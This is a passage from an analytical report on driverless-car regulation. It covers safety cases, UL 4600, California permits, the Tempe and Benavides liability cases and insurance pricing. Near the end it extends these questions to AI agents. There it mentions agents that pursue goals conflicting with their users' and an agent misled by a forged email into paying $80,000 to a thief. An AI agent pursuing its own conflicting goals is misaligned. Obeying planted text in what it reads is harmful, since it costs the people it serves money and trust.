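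These measures work to the extent that something other than the driving system can check the limit. A position, a clock, a published schedule and an official's message all qualify. "No confusing lane closures" does not. (Operators of software agents face a similar difficulty, since they can block access to an account more easily than they can block a type of situation.)

A car must be able to handle any hazard that limits on where it drives can't exclude. Shinde and colleagues, who work for the truck developer Torc Robotics, argue that an operating domain describes where a car may drive but not what it must be able to do there. They propose adding "competencies", each combining an action, the conditions and a measurable standard, such as changing lanes in rain at 105 km/h with a two-second gap. Engineers can then generate tests by combining these actions with the layers of the domain. For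 a construction zone, they might vary the spacing of the cones, the light, the traffic behind and the position of the warning sign, and check whether the car ever enters the closed lane.

This only helps if someone remembers to list construction zones. Shinde and colleagues list eight freeway behaviors, including merging, emergency braking and responding to emergency vehicles. None of the eight covers lane closures, and temporary modifications aren't among the layers they consider dominant on highways. They stress that the list is illustrative, but it shows how easily a competent team can leave construction zones, the part of freeway driving that got Waymo banned, out of its description.

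The DMV's order combines the two approaches. It bars Waymo's cars from freeways, and Waymo must show that they can handle closures before they may return. The regulation doesn't specify how many closures the cars must handle or how many mistakes they may make, so the department will have to judge whether Waymo's evidence is good enough.

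## Can a written safety argument do what tests cannot?

No company can test its cars on every lane closure they will meet, so a company that wants to return to the freeway has to explain why its results on the closures it tested should hold for the rest. A safety case puts that explanation in writing, where outsiders can challenge it. A safety case can also address dangers too rare to appear in any practical number of test miles, but only if somebody thinks of them. There is little public evidence that outside readers catch what the authors miss.

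### Building a case around a siren

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for Britain's defence laboratory, divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, evidence is factual material such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. "The system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the person writing the case breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support or refute each one. An assumption is a claim made without justification.

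Suppose a company claims that its cars obstruct fewer than one in 1,000 of the emergency vehicles that approach them with lights and siren on. A car could fail to notice the vehicle, or it could notice and respond badly, perhaps by stopping in the only open lane. The company makes a sub-claim about each failure (all the numbers here are invented):

- The cars miss fewer than 3 in 10,000 emergency vehicles. As evidence, the company has 10,000 recorded encounters with no misses.
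- When the cars do notice, they respond badly fewer than 5 times in 10,000. As evidence, it has 6,000 simulated encounters with no bad responses, and track tests that check the simulator.

Both limits follow from the zero-failure rule. Together they allow at most 8 failures in 10,000, which satisfies the top claim. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so the company can be at least 90% confident that both hold.

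This arithmetic is valid only if the recordings resemble the emergency vehicles the cars will meet and simulated cars respond as real ones do. Bloomfield and colleagues call a reason to doubt a claim a "defeater". A track test in which the car blocks an ambulance would be a rebutting defeater, because it is a reason to think the claim false. Finding that all 10,000 recordings were made in daytime would be an undercutting defeater, because the claim might still be true at night but the company would have no evidence for it. The company could then collect night recordings or limit the claim to daylight.

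### How a company finds out that its case is wrong

A safety case can be sound at launch and fail later. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) lists frequent software updates, unforeseen changes in the environment and unforeseen rare situations among the causes. In the siren example, the fire department might buy engines with a different siren.

Companies can watch for such failures with safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to revise its argument. How smoothly a car corners usually doesn't qualify, because it may have nothing to do with safety.

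A single incident doesn't necessarily refute a claim. If the fleet meets 20,000 emergency vehicles a month, the claimed limit allows six misses. Two misses would be consistent with the claim, but fifteen or more would happen by chance in only about one month in 700, so the company should then conclude that the claim is false. A car that failed to detect a siren won't have logged it, so staff would need to count misses by reviewing recordings or comparing the cars' logs with the fire department's dispatch records. A second indicator could track how often the cars meet types of emergency vehicle that were missing from the original recordings, which might give a warning before the misses begin.

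### UL 4600 and the checklist

The federal brake standard requires an ordinary car to stop from 100 km/h within 70 meters. An inspector can check this by measuring the distance, without judging how the company designed its brakes.

UL 4600, a voluntary standard for driverless vehicles, concerns the quality of the safety argument rather than the technology. It first appeared in April 2020 and runs to 281 pages (Mobility Engineering, *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*). Its third edition added trucking examples (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). Companies can assess their own conformity or have an independent assessor do it.

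The standard contains no pass/fail criteria for safety. For example, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), a company that claims its cars perceive their surroundings acceptably must report at least how often they miss real objects and how often they detect objects that aren't there. The company decides how many misses are acceptable and has to defend that number. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that whoever writes the safety case even has to define what "safe" means.

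UL 4600 includes long lists of hazards and topics to consider, but its publisher describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and expects design teams to add their own items. A company that worked through every list but overlooked a hazard specific to its cars would have a defective safety case, even though ticking every box would be enough under a checklist standard.

Two older car standards cover parts of the problem. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a braking computer that fails. ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but whose design isn't good enough. The wrong priorities described in Waymo's freeway recall may be an example of such a design problem. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that these two standards are insufficient for Level 3 automation and above.

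### What California's regulator reads

Under California's old deployment rules, a company had to give the Department of Motor Vehicles a safety assessment only if it had already published one. Since April 2026, each applicant for a deployment permit has had to meet the minimum for test miles and submit a "comprehensive description" of its safety case. The description must cover faults, design weaknesses, risks specific to AI, cybersecurity and daily operations.

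The company must also address 14 topics or justify leaving any out. For remote assistance, it must give the average and maximum communication delay between the car and the human adviser. It must also give examples of safety incidents it has detected and describe how it dealt with them, which is harder to answer in generalities than a request for a safety policy.

The California DMV doesn't receive all the evidence. In its final statement of reasons, the department says the evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous", so a company need only describe it and explain how it supports the argument. The department doesn't prescribe a standard either, but companies must say which standards they used. In the siren example, the department might read that the cars noticed all 10,000 emergency vehicles without learning that every recording was made in daytime. It has the power to ask, but a reviewer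 would first have to suspect the problem.

The law firm Covington notes that the regulations don't define the "unreasonable risk" that would rule out a permit, which leaves the DMV considerable discretion. In slides from June 2025, Koopman argues that the absence of unreasonable risk is too low a bar because it means only that a car is "not dangerous enough to be recalled", and compares relying on it to choosing food because it is non-toxic.

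Still, California's requirement is much stronger than the federal one. For nearly a decade, NHTSA has encouraged companies to publish safety self-assessments, but these are voluntary and NHTSA neither approves nor comments on them. Covington says companies have tended to submit high-level narratives.

DMV staff read the California submissions and may bring in outside experts, whose contracts require confidentiality. The $3,275 application fee would pay for about 22 hours of an expert's time at an assumed $150 an hour. That is too little to seriously challenge an argument covering an entire driving system, though the department may have other money for reviews.

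The public sees less than the department does, because companies submit a second version with confidential business information blacked out, and only that version may be open to public-records requests. Under the old rules, Waymo sued to keep parts of its permit application secret after somebody requested it in 2021, and the DMV didn't oppose an injunction. The Sacramento County Superior Court granted one in *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), finding no evidence that secrecy would conceal fraud. Gizmodo reported that Waymo had wanted to black out even the DMV's own questions.

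Companies have a legitimate interest in hiding designs from competitors, but Waymo or Zoox could publish its main safety claims, the thresholds for its safety indicators and whether it has crossed them without revealing how its software works. If the company's safety argument and the regulator's questions are both secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the review found any problems.

### Britain, the European Union and the United Nations

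Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a more definite target than California's rules. Ministers must write safety principles that aim to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than Waymo's human benchmark, which includes drunk drivers.

Under the Act, each authorized vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", the organization that puts the vehicle forward for approval. It may be the vehicle manufacturer, a software designer or a joint venture between them. The Law Commissions, whose recommendations led to the Act, wanted this entity to submit a safety case. After approval, the entity must keep the vehicle up to standard and share safety information. The government can fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorization. Withholding safety information or giving false safety information can be a crime. As plans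 stood in late 2025, the full system was due in the second half of 2027, with pilot taxi and bus services possible from spring 2026 under a separate permit.

The European Union has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. The approval authority reviews the maker's safety documents, audits how the company manages safety and has the vehicle tested, so it doesn't rely on the written argument alone. The regulation gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, which is one death per 250 million miles at an average of 25 mph. A maker would need to drive 750 million miles without a death to show, by the zero-failure rule, that its vehicles meet the limit. No maker could do that before approval, so any claim to meet the limit has to rest on an argument that combines several kinds of evidence.

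The 2022 regulation initially limited approvals to 1,500 cars of each type a year, and in 2025 the European Commission said it planned to loosen such limits. National authorities also kept their power to decide where driverless services may run.

The United Nations forum that writes international vehicle rules already has a regulation for Level 3 driving. It has been preparing a broader one for automated driving that would combine a safety case, an audit of the company, track and road tests, and monitoring after approval. As of 2025, a vote was scheduled for June 2026. Countries that apply UN regulations generally accept one another's approvals under an agreement the United States hasn't joined, so the forum also planned a parallel text for countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

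Official tests can expose a false claim that someone reading a company's documents would miss. But the International Transport Forum warns that companies may tune their cars to known scenarios, and that scarce data make rare situations hard to test. Authorities therefore need to vary the tests, and they still have to judge whether the company's safety argument covers what the tests leave out.

### Waymo's case and its auditors

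Waymo (2023) offered its safety-case method as a blueprint for other companies, and said it had long advocated regulation based on such cases. (The requirement would also cost Waymo less than a newcomer that had to write its first one.)

*Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarizes Waymo's method as "layered, credible, and dynamic". Waymo looks for hazards in the car's hardware, its driving behavior and the running of the fleet, and decides what is acceptable for each. A separate assessment covers whether the argument and evidence are credible. The safety case is a prediction before launch, and Waymo checks and refines it as its cars drive.

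In November 2025, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case and remote assistance programs over several months. According to EVMagz, the auditors confirmed that the safety-case program followed an industry best practice and ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance arguments.

Such an audit can establish that a company has a sound process for writing safety cases, but not that every claim in them is true. Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in the same month, and five months later its cars began entering closed construction zones. These incursions show why a city shouldn't treat the audit as proof that the cars can handle freeways. It's unclear whether TÜV SÜD made a mistake, because Waymo hasn't disclosed what its safety case claimed about those zones or whether the auditors examined that part.

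An earlier review came closer to testing the cars themselves. In December 2024, Waymo said TÜV SÜD had reviewed its work with emergency responders. The review included closed-course tests of whether the cars recognized officers' instructions and could handle active accident scenes, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024). Nearly two years later, a Waymo car still tried to pass the highway patrol on Interstate 280. The software had changed since the review, and the tests may not have included a similar situation. The invented siren case would have missed this failure too, because its top claim covers only vehicles approaching with their sirens on.

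### Can anyone challenge the author?

The best argument for safety cases is that a company can examine a danger before any of its cars encounters it. Engineers could have asked what a car would do at a flooded road, worked out how well its sensors estimate the depth of water, and tested the answer on a track. If they relied on mileage alone, they would learn of the danger only after a car drove into a flood. Koopman told Ansys, a maker of simulation software, that trust requires good engineering, feedback from the field and a strong safety culture "beyond a practical amount of testing". He has a stake in the method, since he was chief technology officer of a company that helped produce UL 4600.

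Waymo's record shows the limits of this argument. The company published its safety-case method three years before it recalled its cars because of problems with flooded roads and construction zones. Either its safety case didn't address those hazards properly, or some of its claims about them were wrong.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find supporting evidence and overlook the rest. The standard example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case had failed to deal with the design flaws responsible. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Haddon-Cave also criticized the project's independent adviser for failing to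 do its job.

Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias, missing hazards and too little testing among their sources of doubt. They suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the original claim. In the siren example, a second team might search for the emergency vehicles that the cars are most likely to miss, such as an unmarked police car at night. The team would need the underlying recordings and the ability to understand them, but California's regulator doesn't routinely receive those recordings.

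The regulator also needs people who can follow the argument. The International Transport Forum says public authorities will find it hard to build these skills because the expertise is concentrated in private companies. Other industries show that the problem can be solved. In 2009, Britain's nuclear regulator objected that the control and safety computers in the EPR, a French reactor design, weren't independent enough of each other, and the designers added a backup system that didn't rely on computers.

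There is no well-known case of an outside review of a safety case stopping, delaying or narrowing a driverless car launch. That is weak evidence that the reviews have no effect, since regulators keep many of their questions confidential and companies seldom publicize the weaknesses they fix. A company's own safety case can affect its plans. Aurora postponed its driverless truck launch from the end of 2024 to April 2025 while it finished validating its system, though it made that decision itself. California could make the effect of outside review easier to judge by publishing, with each permit, the main objections its reviewers raised and what the company changed in response.

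## Who is liable when no human is driving, and would the answer fit AI agents?

After a serious crash, an injured person's lawyer can demand documents that California's regulator keeps confidential, and a jury can make the company pay. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent crashes even where no permit rule applies. It is fairly clear whom to sue over a robotaxi crash, because one company usually develops the software and runs the service. AI agents often have no single company that does both. The two best-known American cases about automated driving leave much unsettled, since both involved a person at the wheel.

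### What an injured road worker would have to prove

Most American claims over car crashes start with how carefully the driver drove. If one of the Waymo cars that entered the closed lanes on US 101 in November 2026 had hit a road worker, there would have been no driver, and the worker would have had to rely on other arguments. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) sets out those arguments.

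Negligence means failing to take reasonable care to prevent a foreseeable injury. The worker could argue that Waymo was careless to return to freeways, since the incursions of April and May made another foreseeable. Waymo would answer that it had stopped driving on freeways, recalled its software and fixed it. The worker would have to prove that Waymo was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury.

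Under product liability, a commercial seller must pay for injuries caused by a defect in a product's design, manufacture or warnings, even if the seller wasn't careless. Florida courts use two tests for a design defect. The first is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The second is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and whether leaving it out made the product unsafe. Under the second test, the worker could argue that Waymo should have routed its cars around published closures. But Waymo sells rides, not cars, and Weil and colleagues note that a software developer's liability may depend on whether a court treats the driving software as a product or a service.

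Either claim would need expert witnesses, which may be worthwhile for a serious injury but not for a scrape that does $3,000 of damage to a parked van. The van's owner depends on the company or its insurer being willing to settle.

Compulsory insurance makes sure that whoever is liable can pay, but it doesn't settle who was at fault. California, for example, requires a company to have $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee before it tests automated cars. Weil and colleagues expect the burden of insurance to move from individual drivers to manufacturers and software companies, many of which are large enough to cover their own losses.

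### Tempe: the supervisor is convicted

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

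Uber faced no criminal charge. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the decision to another county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, in a short letter that gave no reasons. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but can't punish anyone, blamed Vasquez's inattention first and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers as contributing factors. Uber had switched off the car's automatic emergency braking and relied on the driver to step in. Vasquez's lawyer argued that a crash was a matter of "when" with only one employee in the car.

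The outcome gave safety drivers a strong reason to watch the road but gave companies little reason to help them do so. Putting a second employee in the car costs a salary, and prosecutors didn't treat Uber's failure to do so as a crime. The threat of prosecution also can't keep a person alert for hours while supervising a system that rarely fails. It might make drivers take over sooner, but companies wanted to report fewer takeovers at the time.

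Uber suffered in other ways. It settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, Arizona's governor barred it from testing in the state, and other companies slowed their programs. All of that happened long before the plea, which came after Uber had sold its self-driving unit, so the prosecution probably did little to change how companies behaved.

### Benavides: a jury splits the blame

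In April 2019, George McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot on a rural road in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His Model S ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so McGee was still the driver, and he admitted that he hadn't been watching the road.

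In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami nevertheless found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025), while McGee settled separately.

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed claims of faulty manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but allowed those about Autopilot's design and warnings. The plaintiffs said the car should have had a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane.

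The evidence for the first two was strong. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee switch Autopilot on elsewhere. In the three months he owned the car, McGee received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often got around them by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and resuming Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict him. After a fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers better, but Tesla did not respond.

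The evidence on causation was weaker. McGee had pressed the accelerator, overriding the 45 mph limit that Autopilot imposes on such roads. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that keeping Autopilot off the road would not have stopped him from accelerating, and that he might have crashed without it. The case against Tesla therefore relied on the argument that Autopilot had made him complacent. That argument may be easier to win on behalf of bystanders like Benavides Leon and Angulo, who had never chosen to use Autopilot, than on behalf of a driver. In an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the jury cleared Tesla after hearing that the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

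Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and public reports show no ruling as of early December. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, 2026). The cap would be about $128 million if based on Tesla's share of the compensation.

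Business groups argue that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering one safety feature without adding others, and that carmakers will respond by leaving new features out. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) points out that braking for objects outside the lane could cause false alarms, and a car that brakes needlessly may be hit from behind. That is a fair objection to the third alleged defect but a much less convincing one to the first, because a car that limits its speed to 45 mph away from highways already detects what kind of road it is on. The brief also says that McGee "overrode every safety feature", although both sides had agreed that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree.

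If the verdict stands, companies selling supervised systems will have a financial reason to block their use on unsuitable roads and to lock out drivers who keep ignoring warnings. They will also have a reason to collect less evidence of misuse, since Tesla's records of McGee's strikeouts helped the plaintiffs. The judge later sanctioned Tesla over crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist but that a researcher had recovered. Liability works poorly when the defendant controls the evidence, which is a good argument for requiring companies to record and keep it. The verdict changes little for drivers, because the jury still assigned McGee most of the blame.

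### Britain pays the victim first

British law treats punishing bad driving and compensating the victim as separate problems. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a "user-in-charge" is someone who is in position to control the car but isn't controlling it, because an authorized self-driving feature is on. If the car runs a red light, that person has generally committed no offence. This protection has exceptions, and responsibility can return to that person after the car gives adequate warning.

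The company that obtained the car's authorization is responsible for how it drives. A car with no user-in-charge, such as an empty taxi, must also have a licensed operator to oversee it, according to the law firm SHMA's summary, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Penalties therefore fall on companies that can change the software or how the fleet runs.

Under an earlier law, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer pays the victim when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* explains that the insurer can then claim the money back from anyone else at fault, such as the manufacturer. If the vehicle has no insurance, the owner pays. Victims who were partly to blame may receive less.

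In Britain, the injured road worker would only have to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself. The owner of the scraped van would benefit even more, because he or she would not have to prove a software defect to recover $3,000. The insurer could decide later whether to pursue the manufacturer, and would be better able to do so because it can hire experts and compare many similar claims. But if insurers rarely pursue manufacturers, the manufacturer will bear the cost only through higher premiums.

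The user-in-charge rule wouldn't have protected Vasquez, who was supervising a prototype, or McGee, who was using driver assistance. It protects only users of features that the government has authorized to drive without a person watching. The government has to decide that a car can drive unwatched before it can fairly excuse the person inside.

### What insurers can measure

Insurers' liability claims reflect who had to pay for a crash, which the federal crash reports do not. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims, reductions of 88% and 92%. Compared with human drivers in newer cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

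The injury result implies that human drivers would have had about 25 claims. Because there were only two actual claims, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 71% to 99% due to chance alone. Claims also leave out near misses, as crash counts do.

Setting a price for a new city is harder than measuring the record in an old one. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, starts from credibility theory, the method insurers use when a customer has too little history to be judged on its own. The insurer takes a weighted average:

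estimated rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

The weight Z lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the amount of experience. Phoenix had the most miles, about 47 million, but its Z was only 0.455. It had 2.90 reported crashes per million miles, against an average of 5.59 for the four cities studied, so its estimated rate was 4.37. Austin, with 7 million miles, had a Z of 0.12.

For a city with no driverless miles at all, Jang's model borrows from similar cities, judging similarity by roads, population and past crashes. It treats Boston as being like San Francisco, and Denver as being like Austin and Phoenix. The forecasts are very uncertain:

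| City | Median forecast, crashes per million miles | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Denver | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 |
| Boston | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 |
| Miami | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 |

The top of Miami's range is about 250 times the bottom, which is too wide to base a sensible premium on. The median forecasts also look too low, because none of the four existing cities had a rate below 2.9. The model attributes much of the existing crash rate to Waymo's main software version, but the forecasts appear to leave that effect out, which probably explains the low medians. Including it would multiply the forecasts by about six and bring them close to the rates in the existing cities.

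The similarity measure is also unproven. When Jang left out each city in turn and tried to predict its crashes, the measure did no better than treating all cities as equally alike. Simulations suggested that it would take about 12 cities to show an advantage reliably. Jang also warns that the measure may miss dangers peculiar to automated driving, including construction zones and emergency vehicles. The public data reveal little about the effects of software changes, since about 99% of the crashes are listed under a single version label. An insurer with Waymo's detailed mileage, update history and claims could do better.

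### Dividing responsibility for an AI agent

The think tank interface, working with the Ada Lovelace Institute, has proposed extending the British approach to agents. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) sorts agents into five levels by how general their tasks are, how much the user controls, and which outside tools they can reach. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close oversight, and liability stays largely with the user. At levels 3 and 4, liability begins to move to the developers and the firms that build the model into a product. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement, and the developers and providers carry more of the liability.

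The principle is sound, because a person who can't control an agent can do little to prevent harm. But British law excuses the user only after the government has authorized the car to drive itself. Without a similar authorization step for agents, a company could sell a highly capable agent, tell customers to check everything it does, and claim that the product is level 2. An employee who has to approve 300 actions a day would then be in much the same position as Vasquez.

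The Benavides verdict shows another problem with relying on levels of automation to assign liability. Autopilot's low level made McGee the driver, but the jury still assigned Tesla a third of the blame because Autopilot's design invited and permitted misuse. Interface offers its levels only as a guide, so a court could still consider such design choices. The court would also have to decide which level applied at the time, since the same agent might draft an email for approval and then move money on its own.

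Weil and colleagues, who include researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, distinguish three ways an AI agent can fail. It may lack the ability to do a task, pursue goals that conflict with the user's, or follow the orders of someone who wants to cause harm. They expect developers and providers to carry most of the liability for the first two, and users for the third. They also suggest that courts could treat an agent somewhat like an employee, whose employer is liable for wrongs committed on the job. They recommend strict liability, which applies however careful the company was, for some AI harms, and compulsory insurance for some uses. Several of the co-authors work for an insurance group, which would gain from such a requirement, though it would also benefit victims.

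### Where the car model stops fitting

Suppose a company's AI agent is paying overdue invoices. It reads a forged email about a supplier's new bank account and sends $80,000 to a thief. One firm trained the model, another built the agent, a third supplied the connection to the bank, and the company itself decided that payments under $100,000 needed no approval. Each can plausibly blame the others. Interface warns that firms using AI products often end up with the legal burden because they have less power in contract negotiations.

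If one insurer had to pay first, as in Britain, an injured outsider would not have to work out who was at fault. This rule is probably the most useful part of the car model to copy for AI agents. It would help the company in this example much less, because the company is both the victim and one of the parties that may be at fault.

An AI agent may also cause a purely financial loss. Car crashes injure people and damage property, the harms that negligence and product liability law mainly cover. American courts often refuse to compensate strangers for financial loss alone. If an agent wrongly rejects a job applicant, for instance, the applicant may lose a year's salary and have no negligence claim. Compulsory liability insurance wouldn't fix this, since an insurer pays only when the law makes its customer liable. Legislators would first have to decide which financial losses create liability.

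Causation is also harder to trace with AI agents. A pedestrian hit by a Waymo car knows when and where it happened and can see which company's car it was, but the job applicant may never learn that an agent was involved. Even with a full log, a claimant would have to show that reasonable care would have prevented the mistake. If investigators run the same task 100 times and the agent pays the thief only three times, the developer can call the result a rare accident and blame the company for not requiring approval. Interface recommends mandatory logs of what agents do and identifiers that show when one is acting, which would help establish what happened but not who should have prevented it.

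Insurers also have little claims history for setting prices. Waymo's 25.3 million miles produced only 11 claims, and those involved one company doing one kind of task. Agents do many kinds of work, and their developers often replace the underlying models, so last year's claims may be of little use in pricing this year's product.

Shared models make the problem worse. Imagine 1,000 firms that each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million in an average year and almost never more than $20 million. If all the firms use the same model and one fault would hit them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second case. Robotaxi fleets also share software, but each car can only hit what is near it, which limits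 the damage from a shared fault.

Some losses may be too large to insure. If an agent could cause $100 billion of damage and its developer could pay only $10 billion, the other $90 billion gives the developer no financial reason to be careful. Weil and colleagues would therefore expand punitive damages, so that a developer pays extra when a failure does limited harm but could have caused a catastrophe. A jury would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe was with almost no data, and the awards could be as unpredictable as the business groups say the Tesla award was. The cap that the three states are seeking in the Benavides appeal would greatly weaken this deterrent, because it ties punitive damages to the harm that actually occurred.

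## Which rules caught dangerous failures?

Courts deal with a dangerous fault after it has hurt somebody. A permit or a reporting rule could reveal the fault sooner, but there are few clear public examples. In one, Pony.ai's report of a minor collision in 2021 led to a fix. In most of the other well-known cases, regulators learned of the problem from a death, a recording or somebody outside the company. After Cruise's worst crash, the company's first two required reports left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

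A regulator can learn of a failure before it causes serious harm, from a mandatory report afterwards, or from outsiders such as firefighters and other drivers. The earliest important case fits none of these well because the state where it happened had asked the company for almost nothing.

### Uber moves to Arizona

In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a permit. It argued that it didn't need one because a safety driver was always in the car (Fortune, 2016). California's DMV disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Within two days Uber was moving the cars to Arizona, which required no such permit (Los Angeles Times, *Uber moves its self-driving cars to Arizona after California revokes registration*, 2016). Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, said the state welcomed them "with open arms and wide open roads" (Automotive Fleet).

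The DMV acted because Uber refused to apply, not because the agency had found anything wrong with the cars. Its order protected people in San Francisco for a while, but it did so by sending the same cars to another city.

Uber had planned to put two people in the front seats in San Francisco, according to CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock* (2016). By March 2018, its cars in Tempe had only one person in them. Uber chose this itself, and California's testing rules didn't require a second person either.

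### What went wrong in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, as an Uber test car approached at about 45 mph. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the next few seconds.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and switched between the two several times before settling on a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian because Uber's design didn't account for jaywalkers.

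The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop within Uber's braking limits. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, it had also programmed the car to wait one second before braking in an emergency, without alerting the driver. Once a crash was unavoidable, the car would slow only gradually, since Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to soften a collision. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

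The car could have stopped if the software had predicted her path sooner. Even within Uber's limits, the car needed roughly 42 meters to stop from that speed, and it was still about 50 meters away when the software first classified her as a bicycle. Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled during automated driving, might also have saved her. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movements. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

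Crash reports would probably not have exposed these faults. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. Watching the driver would have been more useful. Uber had a camera pointed at its safety driver, who looked down toward a phone for 34% of the time the car was moving that night. The company could review such recordings but rarely did.

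IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Arizona state bodies told investigators they had collected no safety information from the companies. The governor had Uber's testing suspended eight days after Herzberg's death. When the NTSB reported 20 months after the crash, Arizona still did not require companies to apply before testing. The board named the state transport department's insufficient oversight as one factor in the crash and recommended that Arizona require an application that includes a plan for inattentive drivers.

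But a permit might not have saved Herzberg. By the time of the crash Uber was also testing in San Francisco, where it needed a permit, and the rest of its Volvo fleet ran the same driving system as the car in Tempe. If California's reviewers noticed that the system didn't allow for jaywalkers, Uber evidently still didn't fix the problem. For a review to be useful, the reviewers would have had to ask specifically how the car predicted people's movements and how Uber kept its drivers alert.

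Pennsylvania wrote its testing guidance with the Tempe crash in mind. A company that wants to test above 25 mph must put a second person in the front seat or give a lone driver enhanced training.

### Two faults that came to light more cheaply

Pony.ai's crash in October 2021 shows how well crash reporting can work. California required companies to report crashes during testing, so the DMV learned of the collision and soon pulled Pony.ai's permit. The federal investigation then traced the crash to the rounding error described earlier. The car had hit a road sign and a divider, but without that crash the fault might have first shown up when a person was in front of the car.

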